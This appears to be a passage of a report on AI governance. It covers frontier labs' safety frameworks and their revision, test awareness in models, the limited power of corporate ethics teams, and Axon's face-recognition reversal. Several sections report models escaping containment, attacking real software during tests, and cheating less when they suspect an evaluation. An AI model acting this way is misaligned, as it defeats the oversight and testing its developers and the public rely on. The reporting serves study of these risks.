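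By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided its controls into three stages, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out.

1. During research, models have no live access to the internet. OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
2. Before employees can use a model, it has to pass a review. OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely while staff use it.
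3. Before the public can use it, the model has to pass another review, and OpenAI adds protections against misuse by customers.

These three reviews give OpenAI more than one chance to stop a model, and the early ones come before the company has announced a launch date. But the reviews are not independent checks if the same executives can overrule all of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a similar document from August, makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some of the claims are modest, such as that catastrophic harm from a certain kind of hidden misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This plain wording helps readers see where the argument is weak, but it leaves open how much risk Anthropic would refuse to accept.

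METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Outside review of this kind can expose a bad argument, but it is much less likely to expose missing or mistaken evidence, because the reviewers see only what the company has written.

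### Rewriting the rules as models approach them

Both companies have revised their frameworks as their models became more capable. They had good reason to, since the first versions described dangers that nobody had yet seen in a working model. But a company also has more to lose by keeping a threshold once its model is about to cross it, which is a bad reason to revise it.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The Decoder pointed out that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Both accounts could be true, because a company can write stricter rules while spending less time checking whether a model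 meets them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework again. Its reason, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, was that the original, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own. This is plausible after the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model under test, not a customer, caused the harm. But the existing framework evidently still had some use, since OpenAI had slowed Astra under it less than two weeks earlier.

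Anthropic's critics have been blunter. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared in May 2025, just before Opus 4 became the first model with level 3 protections, and noted that such commitments were voluntary in the United States. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic listed new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. Three months later, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews the documents that accompany new models, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that readers were "being gaslit" about one of the company's threat models for autonomous AI.

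One way to judge a revision is to apply the old rule to the new model. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards at a score of 60, its latest model scores 70, and it then raises the threshold to 80. The company may have learned that a score of 70 is harmless. But if it publishes only the new threshold, the model appears to have passed comfortably. A company could make its good faith easier to check by reporting the result under both rules and applying the old rule to any model it has already tested.

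### What the law requires

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As enacted, the law also requires them to follow the framework and to publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

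The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to adopt a safety framework, decide before release whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both the Californian and the European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might evade human oversight.

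These laws make it riskier for a developer to ignore its framework or change it secretly, but they let the developer write most of its own thresholds. A Californian developer could raise a threshold, publish its reasons and remain within the law. The laws also do little to ease a developer's fear that a competitor will continue if it stops. Mandatory thresholds for all developers would reduce that fear. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for national safety requirements based on what models can do, and it supported four more bills in California, including one on independent safety assessments.

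### When a model suspects a test

A threshold's reliability depends on the test behind it, and a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. It could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities and so stay below a threshold, or behave unusually well on a test of its conduct.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

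A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to tell when suspicion affected behaviour by examining signals inside the model during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, these signals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might cheat less because it suspects a test, or take more risks because it thinks no real person will be harmed.

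*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how large the effect could be. A researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the researcher added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The researcher called the work very tentative and chose the wording that seemed most likely to reveal an effect. Still, if a framework allowed a cheating rate of up to 10%, Fable 5.2 would pass only with the line added.

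Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. During one of the institute's own tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that belonged to real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, the researchers replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

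Good results deserve more doubt, which matters for frameworks that require safeguards until the developer has ruled out a danger. The more often a model suspects it is being tested, the harder it is to rule out a danger, so a developer that applies the rule strictly will need safeguards more often. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Before relying on a low score, a developer could at least run the same test with and without obvious signs that it is a test, and use the more concerning result.

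## Who can change the product: authority, timing and incentives

Safety frameworks cover a few extreme dangers. For most other harms, such as a feature that works badly for one group of users, the developer has usually made no public promise to act, so the responsible AI team has to persuade the product team. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines these attempts. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies.

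Ahlawat and colleagues asked separately whether companies had adopted ethics procedures and whether those procedures changed products. Participants said a lot about joining product teams, finding problems and developing measurements, but they often knew much less about what the product teams then decided. The paper reports this gap for 12 of the 26 participants.

The staff had far more control over measurement than over mitigation. A new fairness metric requires little of a product team, whereas removing a feature or delaying a launch conflicts with the team's own goals. One ethics team got its fairness metric into the software that its company uses to compare versions of a product. A participant said that adding the metric was one thing, but "having people take action on it is another".

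An applied scientist described being brought in to reduce the harms of a major new product. The company had clear AI ethics guidelines and formal release procedures, but the scientist was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think".

The same scientist described a dispute over the release of a generative AI product. The ethics team feared misuse and wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and easy to sell. After some argument, the product team accepted the ethics team's stricter recommendations for other parts of the system but left the disputed feature unchanged.

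Several of the study's most striking stories come from this one scientist, so they are better evidence that such things can happen than that they are common. The general pattern has wider support. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, an interview study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, cites a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said some of their recommendations had not been implemented. That 80% would include an auditor with only one recommendation out of fifty not implemented, so it does not measure the share of recommendations that fail.

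### The power to block a release

A reviewer who can block a release can directly influence whether the product team adopts a mitigation. In the companies with the most developed procedures, Ahlawat and colleagues found several checkpoints before release, each with named people responsible for approval. Reviewers required essential changes before launch and let teams schedule slower ones for later. This strengthened the ethics staff's position in negotiations, but a postponed mitigation had to compete again for engineers' time.

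Such power seems uncommon. Only a few of the 25 people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a committee that had to approve sensitive uses. A former engineer at a large company said that sometimes no vice president was willing to let the ethics team get in the way of a launch. Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards remain rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a connection to development.

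Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked 13 small groups at a machine learning conference to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could overrule. They proposed giving it to many people, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to outside investors. This shows that people in the field thought a veto was missing, but not that one would work. The participants had also chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their views may not be typical of the field.

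The better evidence comes from individual cases. In one, a radiology product gained safeguards after Microsoft reviewers set requirements for it. None of these studies compares similar launches with and without a veto. The three-month deadline also shows that a formal approval step may achieve little if everyone knows the product will be approved.

### Arriving early enough

A mitigation usually costs more the later it comes. Dropping a feature shortly before launch may mean retraining a model and disappointing customers.

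Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues had good experiences when product teams consulted them during the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. More often, teams came to them after training the model, when corrections were either impossible or had to be rushed before the deadline. One participant thought earlier contact would remove most of the product teams' anger about delays.

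Late reviews also affect what people propose. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had learned that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the end of development. This person therefore focused on mitigations that a team could add at that point, and spent less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. A record of accepted recommendations would make such a reviewer look successful, even if the best mitigations were never proposed.

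Hurried fixes can cause new problems. Before publicly demonstrating its most important new products, one company introduced a list of terms to be blocked everywhere, which broke other systems. Early planning would have helped, but a product manager quoted elsewhere in the study said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret even from colleagues who were trying to plan mitigations.

The evidence for early review is consistent, but the benefit may be smaller than it appears. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the product teams most willing to cooperate often included people with a personal interest in ethics or fairness. If those teams also ask for advice earlier, that interest, rather than the timing, may explain why their products improve.

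### Access to the system and engineers to fix it

Reviewers need to be able to test a system to notice its faults. The applied scientist's product team gave no access to a version that behaved like the one customers would use, and the only effective way to audit the product was to write programs that collected its outputs. Other participants dealt with models that nobody fully understood, because the documentation was incomplete and the original developers had left.

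Lack of access can stop a review at the start, which is clear without an experiment. But access is not enough, because many of the participants who found and measured problems still had little say in what happened next.

A mitigation also depends on managers being willing to commit staff time to building it. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who worked on an app for workplace compliance. His boss wanted the app to show where people were at all times, although most people had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested switching off the tracking whenever someone left the work site. His manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work.

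Money matters for the same reason. A participant in the study by Ali and colleagues asked whether a team that discovered a problem with its data would have money to collect new data or relabel the old data. When there was no money for this, ethics staff sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay from its own project budget.

Later research mostly confirms this. Deng and colleagues report that companies often assign engineers to building models before fairness testing or other responsible AI work. In studies from 2024 and 2025, participants blamed unreasonable deadlines for superficial evaluations. Companies have created more dedicated responsible AI jobs in recent years, but the people in them still say that their work has far fewer staff than core development.

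Start-ups face greater difficulties, according to Deng and colleagues. In a 2021 study they cite, people at small businesses recognised the importance of checking their models for bias, but could do little of it under the pressure to survive. A tiny company may have an advantage in that the engineer who spots a problem might sit next to the founder who can approve the fix. But the founder still has to fund the work, and may have only enough money to keep the company going for a few months.

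An ethics team can make mitigations easier for product teams to adopt. Some of the ethics teams in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues built software to detect harmful content and offered it to every product team in the company. Product teams could then adopt a mitigation without developing it themselves, which probably makes them more likely to agree to it. This approach suits problems that many products share but does little for a harm specific to one product.

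### Goals, promotions and support from executives

Product teams work towards numerical goals, such as revenue or the number of monthly users, and a mitigation that hurts these numbers can hurt the careers of the people who adopt it. Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose less money by restraining its product than by leaving it unrestrained. He never saw strong enough evidence of this during his internship.

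People often got no reward for doing responsible AI work. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, and 11 of them did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some did not know how to mention it in their performance evaluations. In several organisations, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

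Some companies have tried to fix the incentives. Participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that setting joint performance targets with product teams helped them get more consistent cooperation. The streaming platform described earlier made responsibility an official priority after other commitments had repeatedly crowded it out. These accounts fit the idea that teams do what their goals reward, but nobody has measured how many design changes a company made before and after changing those goals.

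A target also needs a number, and the right number is often unclear. When one interviewee recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and there was no legal standard to give them. A company can still pick a figure, but teams may then stop improving once they reach it.

Executives can change several of these conditions at once because they control budgets, hiring and the rules for release. In one company, ethics staff had to ask product teams to take part in an optional review until support from leadership made it compulsory. Some senior leaders also read the reviews closely and questioned data that looked cherry-picked.

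This support is fragile because it often depends on particular people. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months. Executives also don't always want what ethics staff would recommend. At one social media company, executives and product leaders wanted to show less civic and political content of every kind to entertain users better. The information integrity team argued that some of this content was valuable to society.

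A director at another large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was "well-managed" and fairness issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias.

### Law, product quality and public crises

Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments persuaded product teams: the law might require a change, the change might improve the product, or the company might be in a public crisis.

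Legal arguments were the most effective. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Deng and colleagues report that even the prospect of regulation has led companies to write policies, create jobs and set aside money for responsible AI. In studies from 2024 and 2025, work on explaining models' decisions also gained support once customers visibly wanted it.

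Arguing that a change would improve the product avoids a confrontation over values. One participant in the study by Ali and colleagues rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This can work well when users and the company have the same interests, as when a chatbot's false statements drive customers away.

During a crisis, ethics staff gained unusual freedom to act. An engineer at a social media company found product teams more cooperative during elections and periods of unrest. The engineer's team built a tool to distinguish kinds of sensitive content in such periods, and it led to a broader project. But by the time a crisis gives staff this influence, the harm has often already happened. Participants working on generative AI said that people inside the company knew beforehand about some problems that dominated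 the news after a release.

All three arguments express harm to users as a cost to the company. Suppose fixing a fault would cost $2 million in delays, and a scandal over it would cost $20 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, and a manager who considers only the company's finances will leave the fault alone. If a regulator's inspections raise the chance to 20%, the expected loss becomes $4 million and the fix is worthwhile, even though the harm to users is the same.

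Harms that don't hurt the company therefore tend to go unaddressed. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get such work done when there was no legal risk and the work clearly hurt the product's results. Another participant wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that such a small part of the platform would not affect its main goals. Legal pressure can also displace other work. One participant's team moved from making systems easier to understand to compliance, and the participant felt that the team no longer served the products' users.

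The evidence is stronger for outside pressure than for any other condition. It comes from interviews in 2019 and 2023, the later review of 161 papers, and dated records of Snap's dealings with a British regulator and Microsoft's with Dutch buyers. But both companies improved their documents more than their products.

### What individual engineers can do

Software engineers have some power even without a veto, because nobody can build the product without them. Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had felt at work, mostly in 2022, and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents were volunteers from many kinds of organisation and did not all work on AI.

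Whether a concern was resolved depended heavily on its scope. When an engineer reported a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes, the company investigated enthusiastically, since a faulty simulation served nobody's interests, and found a mistake in the data. Concerns about a deliberate feature were harder to resolve, and concerns about the whole business were almost impossible to resolve. An engineer at a payday lender felt there was no point in raising his concern because he would in effect be asking the founders to shut the company down.

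Some engineers refused to do the work. One who worked on hospital software thought a rushed update would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another engineer found that rounding a property's coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested that the software flag borderline cases for a further check. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

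A few projects ended because an engineer resigned, usually one who was hard to replace. After other resignations, the company hired someone else. One respondent later thought it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

Other engineers got further by not mentioning ethics. One researcher worried that software for identifying people by their faces would help with surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for such a hard project, and persuaded them to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. This changed the design substantially, but the company would presumably have recorded it as a staffing decision, so a study that looked only for changes credited to ethics would miss it.

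Refusing was easier for workers who had savings, parents who could help or no dependants. Workers whose visas depended on their jobs had much more to lose, because they might have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Even a friendly boss could make it harder to object. Ali and colleagues report that the pressure falls especially on people from marginalised groups, who may feel most obliged to speak up about discrimination and face the most hostility when they do.

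*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, is slightly more hopeful. The developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, but they often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. An exercise that points out those decisions might therefore help where developers can act alone.

More recent evidence suggests that companies would seldom face mass refusal, and that a company needing only one willing engineer should have little trouble finding one. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers, carried out in 2024 for researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. About 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that monitors citizens.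 Some of them may have thought such a feature justified, so the figure does not measure how many would act against their conscience.

### The main cases compared

The table compares the dispute over the generative product with cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Power over the product | Timing | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed generative product | Ethics team could only recommend | Before release | Product team wanted a feature it could sell | Limits elsewhere; disputed feature stayed |
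| Firm whose data scientists ignored templates | Governance team could only advise | Sometimes after the decisions | Clients wanted proof of compliance | No design change recorded |
| Streaming platform's 107 assessments | Not reported | Not reported | Company made responsibility a priority | Several improvements; number of changed systems unknown |
| Microsoft's radiology summaries | Reviewers could impose requirements | Before release | Internal rules | Feature off by default; radiologist must approve drafts |
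| Snap's My AI | Regulator could restrict use of data | Months after launch | Threatened order | Warning restored; parental switch added, perhaps for other reasons |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Netherlands | Buyers could advise against using it | After release | Lost sales | Limit on keeping some data; many changes to documents |
| Chinese weather software | Managers could stop the testers | After developers had built it | Leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment | Leaders stopped the attacks; no fix recorded |
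| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Testers reported faults and OpenAI decided | From two months before the first launch | Specific faults and repeated tests | Gaps closed; classifiers retrained |
| GPT-4o update | Testers could only express doubts | Just before launch | Good scores favoured release | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| Claude Opus 4 | Published policy required safeguards | Preparation began before launch | Public promise | New classifiers and security controls at launch |
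| OpenAI's Astra | Published framework required safeguards | During development | Test result and a recent attack | Slower development; limited access to hacking tools |

Staff who could only advise did not get the change that mattered most when the product team or management resisted. Authority may matter less when both sides already want the same thing. The government tests of OpenAI's safeguards, for example, led to real changes even though OpenAI had the final say. OpenAI wanted the faults found, had engineers ready to fix them and gave the testers unusually good access. It could also close a gap in a filter without giving up a feature.

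The regulator and the Dutch buyers had considerable power but used it after release, and they obtained fairly small changes to the products. The larger changes, at Anthropic and with Astra, followed rules that applied before launch. However, the effects of authority and timing can't be separated in these eleven cases, because most of the cases with strong internal rules also had early reviews. The companies supplied much of the evidence for the successes, while the evidence for the failures comes mostly from anonymous interviews.

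### Would these products have changed anyway?

A company that gives reviewers real power may already have wanted safer products. If so, the power reflects the company's good intentions, and a reluctant company that copied the procedure might get no benefit from it. Anthropic itself wrote the rule it followed with Opus 4, so that case fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that the rule mattered.

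Snap and Microsoft are harder to explain in this way, because the pressure came from outsiders and neither company had chosen it. Snap restored its warning only after the regulator's criticism. But this is evidence that outsiders have power, and it may not apply to an internal reviewer paid by the company.

Companies may also accept cheap changes and reject expensive ones, whoever asks for them. In an invented example, two companies each adopt 90% of cheap fixes and 30% of expensive ones. Reviewers at the first company have a veto and propose 30 cheap fixes and 10 expensive ones. Reviewers at the second have no veto and propose 10 cheap fixes and 30 expensive ones. The first company adopts 30 of its 40 proposed fixes and the second adopts 18, even though the veto doesn't change the adoption rate for either kind of fix.

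| Company | Cheap fixes adopted | Expensive fixes adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a veto | 27 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Without a veto | 9 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The veto appears to raise the adoption rate by 30 percentage points, although it has no effect. Researchers would have to record the cost of each proposal to avoid this mistake, and none of the interview studies did.

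In the dispute over the generative product, every recommendation involved the same company, ethics team and launch, but the product team accepted some and rejected one that would have removed a feature it wanted to sell. This is some evidence that acceptance depends on what a team would have to give up, although the recommendations may also have differed in how convincing they were.

Whether developers adopt a mitigation does not depend only on how much it burdens them. Keeping the radiology feature off by default probably reduced its use, and OpenAI slowed work on a leading model while competitors continued. Both cases involved rules or reviewers with authority. Authority may matter mainly for burdensome mitigations, since product teams will often accept easy ones from anyone who asks.

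A lack of knowledge may matter as much as a lack of power. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 papers that report low priority for responsible AI, and more than 120 that report too little expertise or training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. A reviewer with a veto and a poor understanding of fairness metrics could insist on the wrong change. The counts show how often researchers encountered each problem, but they don't show which one prevented more design changes.

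### The case for leaving the decision with product managers

Someone has to weigh a possible harm against the benefits of a product, its cost and its effect on other users, and product managers usually know most about these matters. The applied scientist who heard that the findings would not matter still thought that product managers should make the final decision. The scientist saw the job as explaining how important the ethics measurements were, and accepted that the model also had to be useful and affordable. Several other participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues also thought their role was mainly to provide information.

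A reviewer with a veto has an incentive to be too cautious, because reviewers may get the blame for a scandal but little credit for a useful product. Caution can also cause harm. The applied scientist warned that a company can leave out the people it means to protect when it blocks or alters outputs that mention certain identities.

A separate reviewer with full responsibility might also give the product team an excuse to stop thinking about harm. Ali and colleagues found that some product teams already treated ethics as somebody else's problem, even when only they understood the model well enough to fix it. Microsoft used a related argument when it laid off one of its ethics teams. According to *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), the company said it had moved members of the central team into its product teams.

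These are good reasons to keep product managers involved, but weaker reasons to let them decide alone. A manager whose promotion depends on a launch has a conflict of interest, however well they know the product. Product teams that handled ethical problems without consulting the specialists sometimes produced mitigations so poor that the specialists had to rebuild them.

A company could leave ordinary trade-offs to the product manager and let reviewers refer serious ones to an executive whose pay does not depend on the launch date. The manager would have to give written reasons for rejecting a mitigation. Decisions would still draw on the manager's knowledge of the product, and warnings would be harder to ignore, although the executive might side with the manager every time. Researchers could also compare the written reasons with the released product.

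However a company divides the decision, its product managers need to know that the specialists exist. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one of them had.

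## Whether the changes last

A company that restricts a product can lift the restriction later, and outsiders may not notice. The people who asked for the restriction may leave, or a competitor may offer the missing feature. Managers may rewrite the rule, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their safety frameworks, or keep it but speed up the review until it catches less.

Lifting a restriction is sometimes right. If a chatbot refuses questions about medicine doses, and tests show that a new version answers them as safely as a pharmacist would, the refusals only hurt users. That justification is missing if the chatbot is no safer and the company just wants to match a rival. Companies often have both reasons, and they will usually prefer to talk about the first. Outsiders can judge a reversal more easily if someone wrote down in advance what evidence would justify it.

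### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and leads the market in police body cameras, set up a board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI. The board could not approve or block products, but according to its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), engineers answered members' detailed questions and Axon never refused the board information.

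The report advised Axon not to develop face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. Axon agreed, and the Policing Project announced the decision the same day in *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

Axon might have held back anyway. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had already told investors in August 2018 that facial recognition was too inaccurate, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. Political pressure was also growing. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that San Francisco had just banned the city's own use of face surveillance and that a California bill would keep the technology off police body cameras. But Smith gave the board some credit in an interview quoted in *Taser Maker Won't Use Facial Recognition Bodycams*, saying that without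 it "we may have moved forward before we really understood what could go wrong". The board probably turned Axon's hesitation into a public commitment, which is harder to abandon quietly.

From the start, Axon promised only to keep face matching off its cameras "at this time", and The Register (2019) pointed out that the company would continue its research.

In 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against a small pilot of Taser-armed drones, which police would have used only where a drone might save an officer from firing a gun. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much bigger plan to install such drones, along with surveillance cameras, in schools and other public places. Nine board members resigned on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they wrote that they had pleaded with Axon to pull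 back and that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The resignations stopped the project after the vote had failed to, but the members who resigned could not use that pressure again. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported the following year that Axon was expected to revive the plan. In October 2025, Axon's president described drones that would wait on school roofs and fly autonomously to an attacker, according to TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025). These press accounts describe Axon's ambitions and don't show that any school has such a drone.

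The departing members also credited the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They acknowledged that Axon had rejected some of their earlier advice.

### Face recognition returns

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers took part, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software looked for about 7,000 people on two watch lists. Trained staff examined any matches later, so officers did not learn of them while on patrol.

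In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that oversight was clearer. Both would be good reasons to reconsider. He also mentioned police demand and the technology's spread elsewhere, which are closer to commercial reasons. Readers can check his case against the board's 2019 conditions.

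| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith said accuracy had improved but gave no figures |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin |
| Clear evidence of benefits before development | The trial was partly meant to find out whether there were any |
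| An open, democratic decision before police adopt it | The police commission raised no objection; the privacy regulator received an assessment on the day of the announcement |

Face recognition has probably improved a good deal since 2019, and a trial in which officers receive no alerts is a fairly cautious way to test it on a moving camera. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press (*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*) that a pilot was a great idea in principle. But he objected that this one lacked transparency and accountability, and wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether new evidence or customer demand mattered more in Axon's decision to run the trial.

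The board that had set the conditions was no longer in place to judge whether Axon had met them. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with insights from a newer body, its Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, but did not describe the council's advice.

Alberta's privacy commissioner said that the police had started without her approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not have to wait for permission, as Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported. She was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). By then, CBC News had obtained records identifying Corsight AI as the software's supplier. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* adds that a fault had stopped the matching for a week, and that Essex Police in England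 had paused their use of Corsight's software after an assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

The 2019 commitment therefore lasted almost six and a half years before a field trial, and perhaps longer for products on sale. When Axon (2026) announced its next camera, the Body 5, in October, it listed several AI features but not face recognition. However, the new camera has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and its longer battery life reduces what the board considered a practical obstacle to continuous face scanning in 2019.

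### Meta's faster reviews

Meta kept its risk reviews but planned to automate most of them. For years, employees had assessed whether new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* cited internal documents showing that software would soon handle up to 90% of these assessments, based on questionnaires that product teams would fill in.

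Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk checks*. The company also said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. Automating routine cases could improve reviews, since a tired reviewer with hundreds of them may miss things, and it could leave more time for difficult cases.

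TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* reported a former executive's warning that the change would create higher risks. Another person NPR interviewed thought Meta needed more AI to work quickly and well, but wanted people to check the software's decisions. The questionnaire has the same weakness as Microsoft's form, because a team that overlooks a danger may never reach a human reviewer.

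There is little public evidence about the results. EPIC, a campaign group, criticizes Meta in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* for changing its chatbots' rules on sexual conversations with children only after news reports. The problem was in Meta's own policy, so the case does not show that automated review is worse, but software that consistently applies a bad policy will repeat the mistake.

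Meta could test the system by having experienced reviewers reassess a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the software's decisions. Even if they found no mistakes in 300 cases, the true error rate could be about 1%. The company would also need to know how often its human reviewers make mistakes.

### Google's principles and the teams that disappeared

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. It removed these exclusions in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the revision by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development, neither of which is evidence that such products had become safer.

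The new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. But Google replaced a list of things it would not build with a commitment to weigh benefits against risks. An outsider could recognise a weapon, but would find it much harder to show that a company had weighed benefits and risks badly. The revision doesn't by itself prove that any product changed.

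Several large developers have also broken up teams that worked on responsible AI or safety.

| Date | Team | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta's Responsible Innovation team | Other teams would continue the work |
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Responsible AI work continued in product teams and a central office |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Most members would join its generative AI work |
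| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people | The work would be integrated across its research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for highly capable AI | Members would move to other teams |

Most of this record comes from press reports about internal decisions and from the companies' replies. The two OpenAI cases have some support from people who left. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the Superalignment team, publicly complained that safety had become less important than new products. Miles Brundage, who had resigned from Axon's board in 2022, announced the end of the AGI Readiness team himself.

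After a company moves its specialists to different teams, there may be no one left who remembers why an old restriction exists. The press reports do not track individual products, so they can't show whether any earlier design changes were lost when the teams were broken up.

### Restrictions that survived

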